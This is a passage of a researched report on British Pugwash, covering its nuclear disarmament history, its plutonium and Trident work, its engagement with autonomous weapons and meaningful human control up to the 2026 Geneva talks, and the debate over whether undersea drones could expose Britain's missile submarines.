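# British Pugwash and its work on military AI and autonomous weapons

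## What British Pugwash is and how it worked on nuclear disarmament

British Pugwash is the UK national group of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, a worldwide movement in which scientists and other experts have met since 1957 to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. British Pugwash says its purpose is to inform the government and the public about scientific matters and the threat from nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. It does this mostly through lectures, webinars, private meetings and short publications. Nuclear weapons are still its main subject. Its *Sitemap* lists 151 posts under "Nuclear Weapons", 40 under emerging technologies and strategic stability, and 35 under remote-control weaponry.

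Most of British Pugwash's work on military AI falls into those two smaller categories and grew out of older concerns. In *Current projects*, British Pugwash connects its work on military robots and autonomous weapons, which has developed since 2013, with a concern for ethical and humanitarian limits on warfare. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Much of the argument about such weapons concerns "meaningful human control", the requirement that people understand and direct a use of force and be able to stop it. Exactly what this requirement involves is disputed.

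Other parts of British Pugwash's AI work concern nuclear weapons. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines. In 2002, Physics World's *Pugwash urges end to weapons* described the force as four boats, each carrying up to 16 Trident missiles with nuclear warheads. A nuclear-powered submarine of this kind, known as an SSBN, is very hard to find at sea, so a country that had lost its cities and bases could still use one to retaliate. This ability, called a second strike, matters for strategic stability, in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. Underwater drones that could track submarines might upset that stability, a worry that led the group to hold a conference in 2016. Software might also upset it if used in nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack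 and decides on, orders or withholds nuclear use.

### Origins

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who came to Britain in 1938, did the most to build Pugwash. In 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to British Pugwash's *Pugwash history*, he resigned once it became apparent that the risk of a German bomb had receded.

Ten years later, in April 1954, Rotblat met the philosopher Bertrand Russell on a live BBC programme, as he recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001). An American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific had recently showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. Rotblat worked out from the radioactivity in the fallout that the bomb had three stages (fission, fusion, then fission again) and so produced far more contamination than the American authorities admitted. He told Russell, who began collecting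 eminent signatures for a public warning. Einstein agreed to sign and then died. Russell heard the news on a flight to Paris and assumed the project was finished, but he found Einstein's signed letter waiting at the hotel.

Russell read out the Russell–Einstein Manifesto at Caxton Hall in London on 9 July 1955. Rotblat chaired the event in case anyone asked technical questions about the bomb. Eleven people had signed the manifesto, nine of them Nobel laureates. It said governments had to "learn to think in a new way" and asked scientists to meet and discuss how to avert the danger.

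The meeting took two years to arrange. After the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, Russell cancelled a conference planned for New Delhi. The organisers instead accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist, to pay for one in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia fishing village where he was born. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China, met there in July 1957. Rotblat thought they would probably fall out, but they agreed to carry on and set up a Continuing Committee of five, three of whom (Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell) were British.

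In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) trace the strong British presence on that committee to these scientists' opposition to Britain's hydrogen bomb programme, its secrecy, and official denials that fallout endangered health. Rotblat ran the international organisation as its secretary and then secretary-general until 1973. In 1995 he and the Pugwash Conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their work to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in world affairs and eventually abolish them.

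### The method, and the argument about its influence

During the Cold War, Pugwash's Continuing Committee chose the participants for its meetings, often on a personal recommendation, and invited them as individuals. A scientist who advised a ministry came without instructions and, in principle, represented nobody. Participants circulated papers in advance and discussed them in private, with no journalists present and an understanding that nobody would be quoted outside the room. The organisers also planned time for informal talk, keeping small rooms free for unplanned conversations and arranging a banquet, picnics and walks on the beach (Kraft and Sachse, 2020, *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*). From the early 1960s, governments that had distrusted the conferences began to send scientific and policy advisers, so critics of nuclear policy met people close to those who made it. Afterwards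 the organisers published a short statement of findings and recommendations, and participants took the more delicate points to their own contacts in government.

The format has changed little. Rotblat distinguished the annual conferences from small workshops, which each dealt with a single political problem and were aimed mainly at governments. Pugwash came to hold up to ten of these workshops a year. *London workshop on No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Milne, 2002) describes one held in November 2002, where 29 people from 15 countries discussed no first use, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. In November 2023 British Pugwash and the international organisation held a meeting in Rome, where 12 people from countries including the United States, Russia, China and India discussed irreversibility, or how to make disarmament hard to undo.

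What has all this achieved? According to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, Pugwash working groups contributed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The group has an episode to offer for each:

- **The test ban.** At a Pugwash meeting in 1962 American and Soviet scientists developed the "black box" idea, sealed instruments that would listen for the tremors of secret tests.
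- **The Non-Proliferation Treaty.** A working group at the 1967 conference went through the American and Soviet drafts and proposed ways to make them more acceptable.
- **The Chemical Weapons Convention.** Pugwash workshops on chemical and biological warfare began in 1959, and the convention owed much, in the group's view, to Julian Perry Robinson, a former member of its executive committee.

Some of these episodes are stronger evidence of Pugwash's influence than others. The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal, and underground tests were what the black boxes were meant to detect. The boxes may have helped the two sides to keep talking, but they did not supply the treaty's terms. The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, which is missing from that short list, is a better case. The Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, who had access to Soviet decision-makers,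 argued for such defences at a Pugwash conference in 1964. He later recorded that a Pugwash meeting the same year had privately changed his mind. He opposed the defences publicly in 1969, a month before the superpowers opened the talks that produced the treaty.

Historians claim less for Pugwash than the group does. Kraft and colleagues distinguish direct influence on policy from influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make it, and conclude that Pugwash arguably had the second and may have had the first. They are cautious partly because many of the relevant papers are still classified and a discreet channel would have left few records anyway. They do point to signs that governments valued Pugwash, such as messages from heads of state to the conferences and later tributes from Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev. Those tributes show that politicians found the meetings useful,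 but not which treaty clauses the meetings changed. The research also doesn't settle the claim about chemical weapons, because it concentrates on the 1950s to the 1970s.

Kraft and Sachse also call it a myth that scientists set aside their nationality at Pugwash, though an indispensable one, because it gave people a reason to come and to keep coming. Participants postured along national lines, most of all during crises. The Soviet members of the Continuing Committee had direct links to the Kremlin, while Rotblat was an outsider in London. This asymmetry was a weakness if one takes the talk of independence literally, but the Soviet members' links also allowed conversations at Pugwash to reach the Soviet leadership.

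### The British group

The 1957 conference set up a British Advisory Committee for Pugwash, which became the British Pugwash Group in 1963 under the physicist Nevill Mott. Scientists including Powell, Rudolf Peierls and Dorothy Hodgkin later guided it. Rotblat chaired its executive committee from 1978 to 1988 and worked in its office opposite the British Museum until his death in 2005.

In 2009 British Pugwash had more than 200 members, about a third of them Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. It asks for a minimum subscription of £25 a year and lets students and people under 35 join free. An executive committee of elected and co-opted members runs it, with elections every year. The committee has included diplomats and soldiers as well as physicists. Peter Jenkins, a former UK ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, joined it in 2014, according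 to British Pugwash (2015), and was chair by 2021. He still held the post in October 2024, when *The Future for UK Defence Diplomacy and Disarmament* (2024) listed him among its contributors. Tim Street was secretary in May 2025, when he co-wrote *The Case for Parliament to Scrutinise the UK’s Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Barwick and Street, 2025).

Subscriptions, a charitable trust, legacies and project grants have funded British Pugwash. The British Pugwash Trust supported the 2002 workshop on no first use, and the group's website now has a page for a Joseph Rotblat Memorial Trust. A legacy from the physicist John Ziman paid for a project, begun in 2009, to plan a UK disarmament institute.

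Student/Young Pugwash UK (SYP-UK) is British Pugwash's wing for students and young professionals. It holds its own annual conference, and the theme in January 2024 was AI, peace and security. Articles from these conferences are the work of their individual authors, and the opinions of the many outside speakers the group hosts do not become its policy.

British Pugwash is loosely tied to International Pugwash. A member of the British executive committee takes part in meetings of the international council, and the two bodies sometimes organise events together. The international organisation has no formal membership, whereas the British group has subscribers and elections, and has long taken positions on its own government's weapons.

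### Work on Britain's nuclear weapons

British Pugwash stated the plainest of those positions on 3 October 2002, fifty years to the day after the first British nuclear test. *An End to UK Nuclear Weapons* (Milne, Beach and colleagues, 2002), published in the group's name, urged the government to decide at once not to replace Trident, which had about 20 years left to run. Its five authors included Rotblat and Hugh Beach, a retired general. They argued that the decision would give Britain a timetable for meeting its disarmament obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and might prompt other nuclear powers to take steps of their own. They also wanted the Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston to stop designing warheads and work instead on verification, which means checking that other countries are not building or testing them.

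In *An End To The UK's Nuclear Weapons?*, John Finney, a co-author and the group's treasurer, set out smaller steps that a government could take even while it kept Trident. He proposed that ministers justify the number of warheads deployed, clarify the circumstances in which they would use them, and place surplus military plutonium under international safeguards. The larger argument failed when the government decided in principle in 2007 to renew Trident.

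British Pugwash also carried out a more technical inquiry into plutonium. Britain had accumulated about 100 tons of it, separated from spent reactor fuel to be burned in a new generation of reactors that never came. In September 2007 the executive committee set up a working group, whose report, *The Management of Separated Plutonium in the UK* (Beach, Crossland and colleagues, 2009), compared three options: "do nothing", "bury it" and "burn it". One member, Jack Harris, opposed burning it so strongly that the group gave every option a champion to argue for it and devil's advocates to argue against it.

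They found that storage was safe enough for some decades but could not continue forever, and that a thief or a crashing airliner could cause a disaster. Burial required a repository some 500 metres underground, which Britain did not have and had spent decades failing to find a site for. Burning the plutonium meant mixing it with uranium to make reactor fuel, which might produce electricity worth £27 billion. But the Sellafield plant built to make this fuel was designed to produce 120 tons a year and had produced only 2.6 tons in 2006/7. Using the whole stockpile would have meant making about 1,500 tons of fuel, which would have taken more than five centuries at the 2006/7 rate.

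The working group did not choose, because too much of the necessary information was secret, some of it for good security reasons and some, the group suspected, to hide a string of management failures. The group admitted that the exercise had failed as an attempt to reach a rational decision. Campaigning organisations rarely publish such admissions, and this one makes the rest of the report easier to trust.

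British Pugwash's *The Management of the UK's Plutonium Stocks* records that the group answered a government consultation in May 2011, and that ministers favoured burning most of the stockpile that December. The government later changed course, announcing in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Plutonium Disposition Strategy* (2025) that it would immobilise the UK-owned civil material in a form fit for underground disposal. The department based the choice on analysis by its own Nuclear Decommissioning Authority. At the end of 2023 the UK held 140.9 tonnes of civil plutonium, of which 24.1 tonnes belonged to other states, according to IPFM's *United Kingdom plans to immobilize civilian plutonium* (2025).

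After 2007, the group's work on Trident shifted from reports to steady work in Parliament. In 2008 it convened the Nuclear Weapons Policy Liaison Group, an informal group of experts who kept in contact with parliamentarians of all parties about Trident's renewal. This work produced four background papers, British Pugwash's *Briefings on Nuclear Security* (2011), on the state of play, deterrence, the early design stage of the new submarines and Britain's role in disarmament. According to British Pugwash's *The Nuclear Weapons Policy Liaison Group*, a 2014 grant from the Network for Social Change paid for a parliamentary liaison officer in time for the 2015 general election.

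One of the group's aims in these years was met when the government delayed by several years its "main gate" decision, the point at which it would commit to building the new submarines. British Pugwash's *Quinquennial Report 2007-2013* (2013) welcomed the delay without taking credit for it. It also said that a recession and budget cuts had drawn attention to the cost of nuclear arms. These financial pressures are probably enough to explain the delay.

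The delay did not lead to disarmament. In 2021 the government raised the ceiling on its stockpile from a planned 180 warheads to 260 and stopped publishing the number deployed. Jenkins (2021), writing as the group's chair, examined both changes in *Pugwash Note on Nuclear Weapon Announcements in the United Kingdom's Integrated Review*. British Pugwash still makes its case to Parliament, now through an All-Party Parliamentary Forum.

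## Armed robots and autonomous weapons, 2010 to 2026

British Pugwash heard the case for banning weapons that choose their own targets three years before it started a project on them. On 26 May 2010 Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, spoke to the group at University College London. The United States was already using two types of armed drone, the Predator and the Reaper, which crews flew remotely. According to British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010), Altmann described American development plans that ran to 2034 and covered vehicles in the air, on the surface and under water. Some were meant to make targeting decisions without human intervention, which raised the question of who would be responsible if one of them committed what would otherwise be a war crime.

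Altmann proposed "preventive limitation", which means restricting a weapon, and if possible banning it, before anyone deploys it. He thought new limits could build on preventive elements in existing agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. These limits would also be meant to prevent arms races and instability, so a weapon could be a candidate for a ban even if its users obeyed the laws of war.

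It is hard to check that states comply with agreements of this kind. A drone that waits for a person's approval before each shot may look the same as one that doesn't, because the difference can lie in the software. Altmann accepted that such agreements would need intrusive monitoring and that many states, including the United States, might resist it. He said the alternative might be greater global instability. Even if he is right, states would still have to be persuaded to accept the monitoring.

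In September 2009 Altmann and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted states to discuss prohibiting armed autonomous systems and limiting the range and weapons of remotely controlled ones. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) report in *Armed military robots* that Altmann had since conceded that a complete ban on new armed uninhabited vehicles was unlikely in the short to medium term. He also proposed a narrower rule, that a human should always take part in the decision to release a lethal weapon.

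### The Birmingham workshop

British Pugwash's own project began with John Finney, the physicist who co-wrote its 2002 statement on Trident. International Pugwash has a seat on UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), an advisory body. At COMEST's 2012 meeting, Finney suggested that it look at military robots. British Pugwash then organised a two-day workshop at the University of Birmingham in March 2013 to identify the questions they raised.

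British Pugwash's *The ethics of military robotics* (2013) reports a discussion among fourteen experts from fields including human rights law, philosophy, psychology and computer engineering. They discussed civilian robots (including those used in policing and against terrorism), remotely controlled weapons, and autonomous weapons, and reached two general conclusions. The first was that the service robotics industry was growing so fast that a gap was opening between effective use of the technology and ethical use. The second was that all three areas urgently needed more research and ethical assessment, to protect the human rights of the people these machines would be used on. These conclusions were milder than Altmann's proposals and did not include a call for a ban.

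The workshop got the subject onto an international agenda. British Pugwash sent a short report to COMEST's meeting in Bratislava that May, and COMEST agreed to consider including the issue in its future work, according to British Pugwash's *The ethics of developing technologies*. Two of the main Birmingham participants then spoke at a joint session of COMEST and Pugwash. Finney continued to work with COMEST, which published a report on the ethics of robotics in 2017. British Pugwash can fairly claim to have helped raise the issue at COMEST, but it is less clear how much the Birmingham workshop contributed to the 2017 report.

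### Finney's case for human control

Finney set out his argument at length in the magazine Responsible Science (2019), relying heavily on COMEST's report. He starts by observing that a robot stands between a person and the outcome of that person's action. He asks who or what takes on the rest of the responsibility if this reduces the person's share. The laws of war offer little guidance, since states agreed the Geneva Conventions in 1949 and the Additional Protocols in 1977, when personal computers were new.

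Finney tests robots against three principles of those laws. Distinction means telling combatants from civilians, and accountability means that someone answers for what is done. He describes the third, proportionality, as matching an action to the perceived threat, which is too loose. The 1977 protocol forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. This stricter wording strengthens his argument, because weighing deaths against military advantage takes judgement that is very hard to reduce to rules.

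With remotely controlled weapons a person still makes the decision, so COMEST objected mostly to the effects of distance on war. It argued that an attacker can kill at no personal risk, that targeted killing denies the victim any chance of justice, and that remote killing offends against human dignity. COMEST recommended that states reconsider using armed drones, as they had reconsidered anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers. It foresaw continuous remote conflict if they did not.

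Finney explains a further problem with autonomy through COMEST's distinction between "deterministic" and "cognitive" robots. A deterministic robot follows a program whose results people can predict, so it is clear who is responsible for what it does. A cognitive robot learns from experience or from teachers, and its programmer can estimate its decisions only statistically. Finney says its behaviour is in essence random and potentially catastrophic outside the conditions in which it learned. "Random" overstates the point, since tests can measure how often a learned system goes wrong in familiar conditions, but wars regularly produce conditions that nobody tested.

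COMEST concluded that deploying autonomous weapons would break international humanitarian law, because the weapons lack the technical ability to comply with the principles of distinction and proportionality. It also held that nobody can legitimately delegate the authority to kill to a machine. Technical improvements could make the first claim false, but the second, if it is right, would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

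### An RAF officer's reply, and the government's

Wing Commander Guy Edwards of the RAF had already answered most of these points in *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, published in the service's journal, *Air Power Review*. He went through the objections one by one and found none of them compelling.

Edwards granted that robots could not yet tell combatants from civilians, but thought it a mistake to assume that they never would. He pointed out that human soldiers often behave badly. In a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines believed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and just 40% of marines would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. He argued that a robot has no desire for revenge, and that it can hold its fire in doubtful cases because its own survival matters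 less. He added that some battlefields, such as a remote desert with a tank formation in it, contain no civilians. The survey is good evidence that soldiers are unreliable, but only trials could show whether robots would do better.

Edwards is more persuasive on accountability. A commander who decides to use a weapon must know its limits, and can take specialist advice on software as commanders already do on law. Somebody can be held accountable for choosing to deploy an unpredictable machine. His solution works less well when the commander took good advice and the programmers were careful, but the machine still killed the wrong people in a way none of them foresaw.

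Edwards responds to the moral objection by arguing that if robots became moral agents, their decisions might be as valid as a soldier's, and if they did not, the people who used them would remain fully accountable. This does not answer COMEST's objection that handing the decision to a machine is wrong even when a human takes the blame afterwards.

Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "autonomous". Edwards used the word for a machine that sets its own rules, which he thought no commander would want. But he also doubted that a human could approve every shot when decisions had to be very fast, and expected people to oversee such systems by setting limits beforehand. Campaigners call a weapon autonomous if it attacks on its own within such limits.

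He also conceded that robotic weapons might lower the threshold for going to war, particularly against an enemy who could not hit back. He accepted that existing international protocols "now appear inadequate" and that new regulation should be in place before the need for it became obvious. He rejected a ban, but his view on timing was close to Altmann's.

An article by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, in the same issue as Finney's, quoted the British Foreign Office as seeing no need for a prohibition because humanitarian law "already provides sufficient regulation for this area". This argument has some merit. Britain reviews its new weapons to make sure they comply with the Geneva Conventions, and a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is unlawful to use among civilians even without a special treaty. But a national review gives other countries little reassurance about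 what Britain is building, and does nothing about arms races. It also doesn't settle the point in dispute, which is how much human judgement the law requires.

### Pugwash and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

Pugwash helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main international campaign against fully autonomous weapons. According to Altmann and colleagues, it met in New York in October 2012 with Human Rights Watch, Altmann's committee, the disarmament group Article 36 and others. The groups decided to form a coalition for a treaty banning the development, production and use of these weapons. The campaign launched publicly at the UK Parliament on 23 April 2013, a month after the Birmingham workshop.

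The Pugwash at that meeting was very likely the international organisation. Finney represented its president, the diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, in the campaign's work, as he did at COMEST. Dhanapala also joined the campaign's delegation to a meeting of experts in Geneva, according to Pugwash's *Disruptive Technologies and Strategic Stability*. Finney was a British Pugwash member who was active in the campaign, but his role does not show that British Pugwash's executive committee had adopted the campaign's demands.

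The campaign soon had a forum to lobby, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive suffering. In 1995 its members had banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. In May 2014, 87 states attended the CCW's first informal meeting on autonomous weapons, and that November the CCW's members decided to continue the discussions.

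Within the UK, British Pugwash mainly hosted debate. In March 2014 it invited Paul Rogers, a professor of peace studies at Bradford. In *Security by remote control*, Rogers (2014) treated drones, special forces and private military companies as parts of one shift towards fighting at a distance. He warned that if the United States could use drones to assassinate people in other countries, it would be hard to deny Russia or China the same right. In November 2021 British Pugwash and SYP-UK held an online panel, "Robot wars?", on the technical, ethical and political problems of drones and autonomous weapons. The speakers included Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK.

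British Pugwash's student wing, SYP-UK, now has the closest connection with the campaign. The *Annual Report of the Executive Committee 2025* calls it an active member of the campaign's UK coalition. SYP-UK does not seem to have led that coalition, at least in 2022, when Cole, Donaldson and colleagues (2022) wrote to the government on behalf of the steering committee. The five signatories came from Drone Wars UK, the United Nations Association (UNA-UK), Amnesty International UK, Article 36 and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

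The coalition wants Britain to support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban those that target people and those that people cannot meaningfully control. It would regulate all others to ensure meaningful human control over the use of force. SYP-UK supports this demand as a member of the coalition. The demand appears in British Pugwash's annual report, in a section by Tim Street, who is SYP-UK's coordinator and British Pugwash's secretary. The report attributes it to the coalition and does not present it as British Pugwash policy.

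This is a more workable proposal than the blanket ban of 2012. It can accommodate Edwards's example of the tanks in the desert, since a weapon built to recognise vehicles might be lawful under the second part if its users kept it under control. But much depends on two definitions that negotiators would still have to settle: when a weapon "targets" people, given that tanks have crews, and what control is meaningful.

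### The universities report

SYP-UK has also worked on the development of the technology in universities. In September 2020 the UK coalition, then made up of 16 organisations, launched a university campaign with students from 12 universities. Healy, SYP-UK's president at the time, wrote about the launch in *UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launches universities campaign*. The campaign aimed to get universities to pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

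UNA-UK (2022) then published a first investigation. It looked at 13 universities and identified 65 research programmes in areas such as sensors, AI and robotics, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR), which publishes *Responsible Science*. The figure should be read with caution because the investigators were assessing the risk that someone might use the research in autonomous weapons, and much of it also has civilian uses. At the 2020 launch, Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave the example of object recognition, which can help a driverless car or identify a military target.

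SYP-UK coordinated an updated version, which British Pugwash expected to be published in autumn 2026. It was not listed in British Pugwash's *Latest publications, events and news* on 5 December 2026, and no findings from it appear to be public yet.

The update will have more to cover, because the Ministry of Defence announced a Defence Universities Alliance in July 2026. Of the nearly 100 universities that applied, 35 have signed its charter. Demilitarise Education's *Defence Universities Alliance*, a hostile account by campaigners, quotes the ministry's aim to "reorientate academia towards Defence and National Security". A university that has joined for that purpose will probably be harder to persuade than one that had never considered the matter.

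### British policy by the end of 2026

Parliament has considered autonomous weapons at least twice in recent years. A House of Lords committee examined AI in weapon systems in 2023, and its report, *Proceed with Caution*, urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control over them. Parliamentary transcripts show that campaigners gave evidence, including Taniel Yusef, who had signed the coalition's 2022 letter. It is unclear whether British Pugwash gave evidence.

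The Commons debated autonomous weapons on 30 June 2025. Around the same time, MPs, lawyers and campaigners discussed the government's approach at a Westminster roundtable. UNA-UK's report on the roundtable quoted the armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, as calling compliance with humanitarian law "absolutely essential". The government still considered the CCW sufficient, but the panellists wanted a new treaty. They also agreed that an operator with only seconds to approve a target does not have meaningful control.

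Britain's Defence Investment Plan of June 2026 allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). In August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

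The Ministry of Defence has also loosened some of its internal checks. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* describes a new taskforce that has £100 million to speed up the adoption of AI and has been given exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. The ministry replaced its AI ethics panel with an "expert advisory group". It is also building a Digital Targeting Web, a network that would combine data from sources such as satellites and drones, rank targets, and assign weapons to them. Richard Barrons, a retired general who helped write the government's 2025 defence review, told MPs that people would supervise the network.

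On that description the web is not an autonomous weapon. But a *Financial Times* headline that summer reported that the military was considering lethal strikes without human approval. This did not mean the military had adopted the option, but it differed markedly from the ministry's earlier statement, which Edwards quoted, that it had no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention.

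Two events in 2026 made these questions less theoretical. On 28 February an American missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 157 people, most of them children. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system that uses AI, and the school had once been part of a neighbouring military site. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised by Drone Wars UK, found that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. Humans were responsible for approving targets, so a rule requiring human approval would not by itself have prevented the strike. In July a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon operating without human involvement. The chance Altmann described to act before deployment has therefore passed for weapons of that type.

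Critics also doubt that Britain would know if its own systems did similar harm. Overton's *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) faults the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Rogers had made a related complaint to British Pugwash in 2014. By then, British drones had carried out some 350 strikes in Afghanistan, and the ministry had released no information about the casualties.

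### The Geneva talks

The CCW talks that began in 2014 came to a decision in November 2026, at a conference to review the convention. Support for new rules was broad. On 29 October, 163 states had backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots. Halfway through the Geneva conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year.

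The CCW decides by consensus, however, so all 128 parties have to agree. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that after a session that ran until nearly five in the morning on 21 November, the conference asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

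Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the new mandate a significant step forward because states had agreed to start drafting. Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The ministry is right that drafting is progress after twelve years of discussion, but the states that blocked a treaty mandate can also block a binding text. Supporters of the two-part treaty may therefore have to negotiate it elsewhere, without the countries whose weapons worry them most.

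## Undersea drones and the Trident submarines, 2014 to 2026

Britain usually has only one of its Trident submarines on patrol at a time, so an enemy that could find that boat might deprive the country of its second strike. Brixey-Williams (2016) pointed out in *Underwater wars and washed up robots* that Britain is more exposed to this than the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council, none of which relies on submarines alone.

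In 2014 British Pugwash began working with the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a disarmament think tank in London, on whether cheap uncrewed vehicles, better sensors and machine analysis of the results could expose a submarine. The subject reached the newspapers in early 2016, a few months before the House of Commons voted to build a new class of submarines, then called Successor and now Dreadnought. The Independent's article *Trident* reported a warning from BASIC's chief executive, Paul Ingram, that underwater drones threatened to make the boats vulnerable. The Ministry of Defence said it did not believe there was a problem, and that submarines would be the stealthiest platform for nuclear missiles even if there were. In *Emerging Technologies*, BASIC replied that this confidence "must surely cover up a deep concern", which is a guess about what officials thought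 in private.

### The 2016 workshop and conference

In May 2016 British Pugwash held a workshop where seventeen scientists, technical experts and academics from Britain and the United States assessed the technology. Naughton and Brixey-Williams, in *Impact of emerging technologies on the future of SSBNs*, quote the workshop's conclusion that the undersea world was becoming more transparent, and that developers of marine robots and sensors aimed to map and sense the entire ocean within five to ten years. Participants expected success to affect submarines' stealth "very significantly", but did not know how long it would take, who would succeed first or whether countermeasures would work.

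British Pugwash, BASIC and the University of Leicester then held a conference with 15 speakers at the National Liberal Club in London on 13 September. Brixey-Williams, BASIC's project leader, pointed out that such warnings were not new. At an International Pugwash conference in the early 1970s, a scientist had reported that new technology removed virtually all the technical barriers to ocean-wide surveillance. Over the next twenty years, strategists mostly concluded that neither superpower could destroy all the other's missile submarines at once.

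In his working paper that spring, Brixey-Williams had imagined "seeker" drones that would follow a submarine for the rest of its patrol or even cling to its hull. They would need renewable power, a top speed above 25 knots and a price low enough for their owners to lose a few. Lord Boyce, a former head of the Royal Navy, thought that even future sensors were unlikely to find a submarine in so much water. Brixey-Williams replied that HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant, both carrying nuclear missiles, had collided by chance under the Atlantic in 2009, so drones waiting near the Clyde naval base and along known routes could find submarines too. But the collision also supports Boyce, since apparently neither submarine had detected the other, though both were among the best equipped in the world.

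British Pugwash commissioned another paper for the conference, *Will the Atlantic become transparent*, in which Brixey-Williams called the idea of transparent oceans too simplistic. He distinguished searching the open ocean from tracking and trailing a submarine, and argued that detecting a submarine at a choke point (a narrow passage it has to use) and then staying in contact is far more efficient than continuing to search the open sea. He thought reliable trailing might be technically possible within a decade or so if a government was willing to pay for it.

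### Ways of finding a submarine

Sound travels further in water than light or radio does, so navies have mostly hunted submarines by listening. Nicholas Makris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a method that uses the ocean as a waveguide. The surface and the seabed trap the sound, so it spreads outwards in a disc instead of a sphere and weakens much more slowly. His team could image an area 100 km across and update the picture every 90 seconds. That interval is long enough for sound to travel 50 km and back, which takes about 67 seconds at its speed in water of about 1.5 km a second.

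Makris's system had picked out herring shoals and an inflated fire hose about 10 metres long. It had also located whales over an area 400 km across just by listening. These results are impressive, but a missile submarine is harder to detect. Whales call loudly and an air-filled hose reflects sound well, while a missile submarine is built to be quiet and has sound-absorbing tiles on its hull. A system that sends out pulses also reveals its own position.

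Submarines might also be detected by their magnetism. A steel hull slowly becomes magnetised in the Earth's field, so navies regularly demagnetise their submarines. David Caplin, a physicist at Imperial College London, assumed a 10,000-ton boat that kept 0.1% of its magnetism after very good demagnetisation (the real figure is classified). He thought that a SQUID, a superconducting sensor sensitive enough to pick up the currents in a human brain, might still detect it from about 30 km.

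Natural variations in the background magnetic field make a distant submarine hard to detect. A submarine's field falls with the cube of distance, and Caplin said that by 100 metres it is already weaker than the Earth's. If the two were equal at 100 metres, at about 50 microtesla, then at 30 kilometres, 300 times further away, the submarine's field would be 27 million (300 × 300 × 300) times weaker, or about 2 picotesla. The real signal would be weaker still, because it would start below the Earth's field. A SQUID can register so small a field in a laboratory, but at sea it would have to distinguish the signal from natural variations that can be thousands of times larger.

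The usual remedy is to connect two opposed loops, which cancel the uniform part of the Earth's field and respond only to the difference in field between them. This shortens the range, because that difference falls with the fourth power of distance. The sensors also need liquid nitrogen or a colder coolant, which makes them awkward to put on a small drone.

Participants gave a much shorter range, 500 metres, for magnetic detection from a single aircraft, and suggested that 1,000 small drones could cover a much greater area at once. As an illustration, a drone that senses everything within 500 metres covers 0.785 square km, so 1,000 of them cover about 785 square km if their circles don't overlap. That is roughly one part in 100,000 of the Atlantic, which covers more than 80 million square km. Spaced a kilometre apart, the same drones would form a line 1,000 km long, and a strait 20 km wide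 would need only about 20, which is why choke points matter so much to the argument. A deep submarine would slip between the drones more easily, since part of the 500 metres is then depth.

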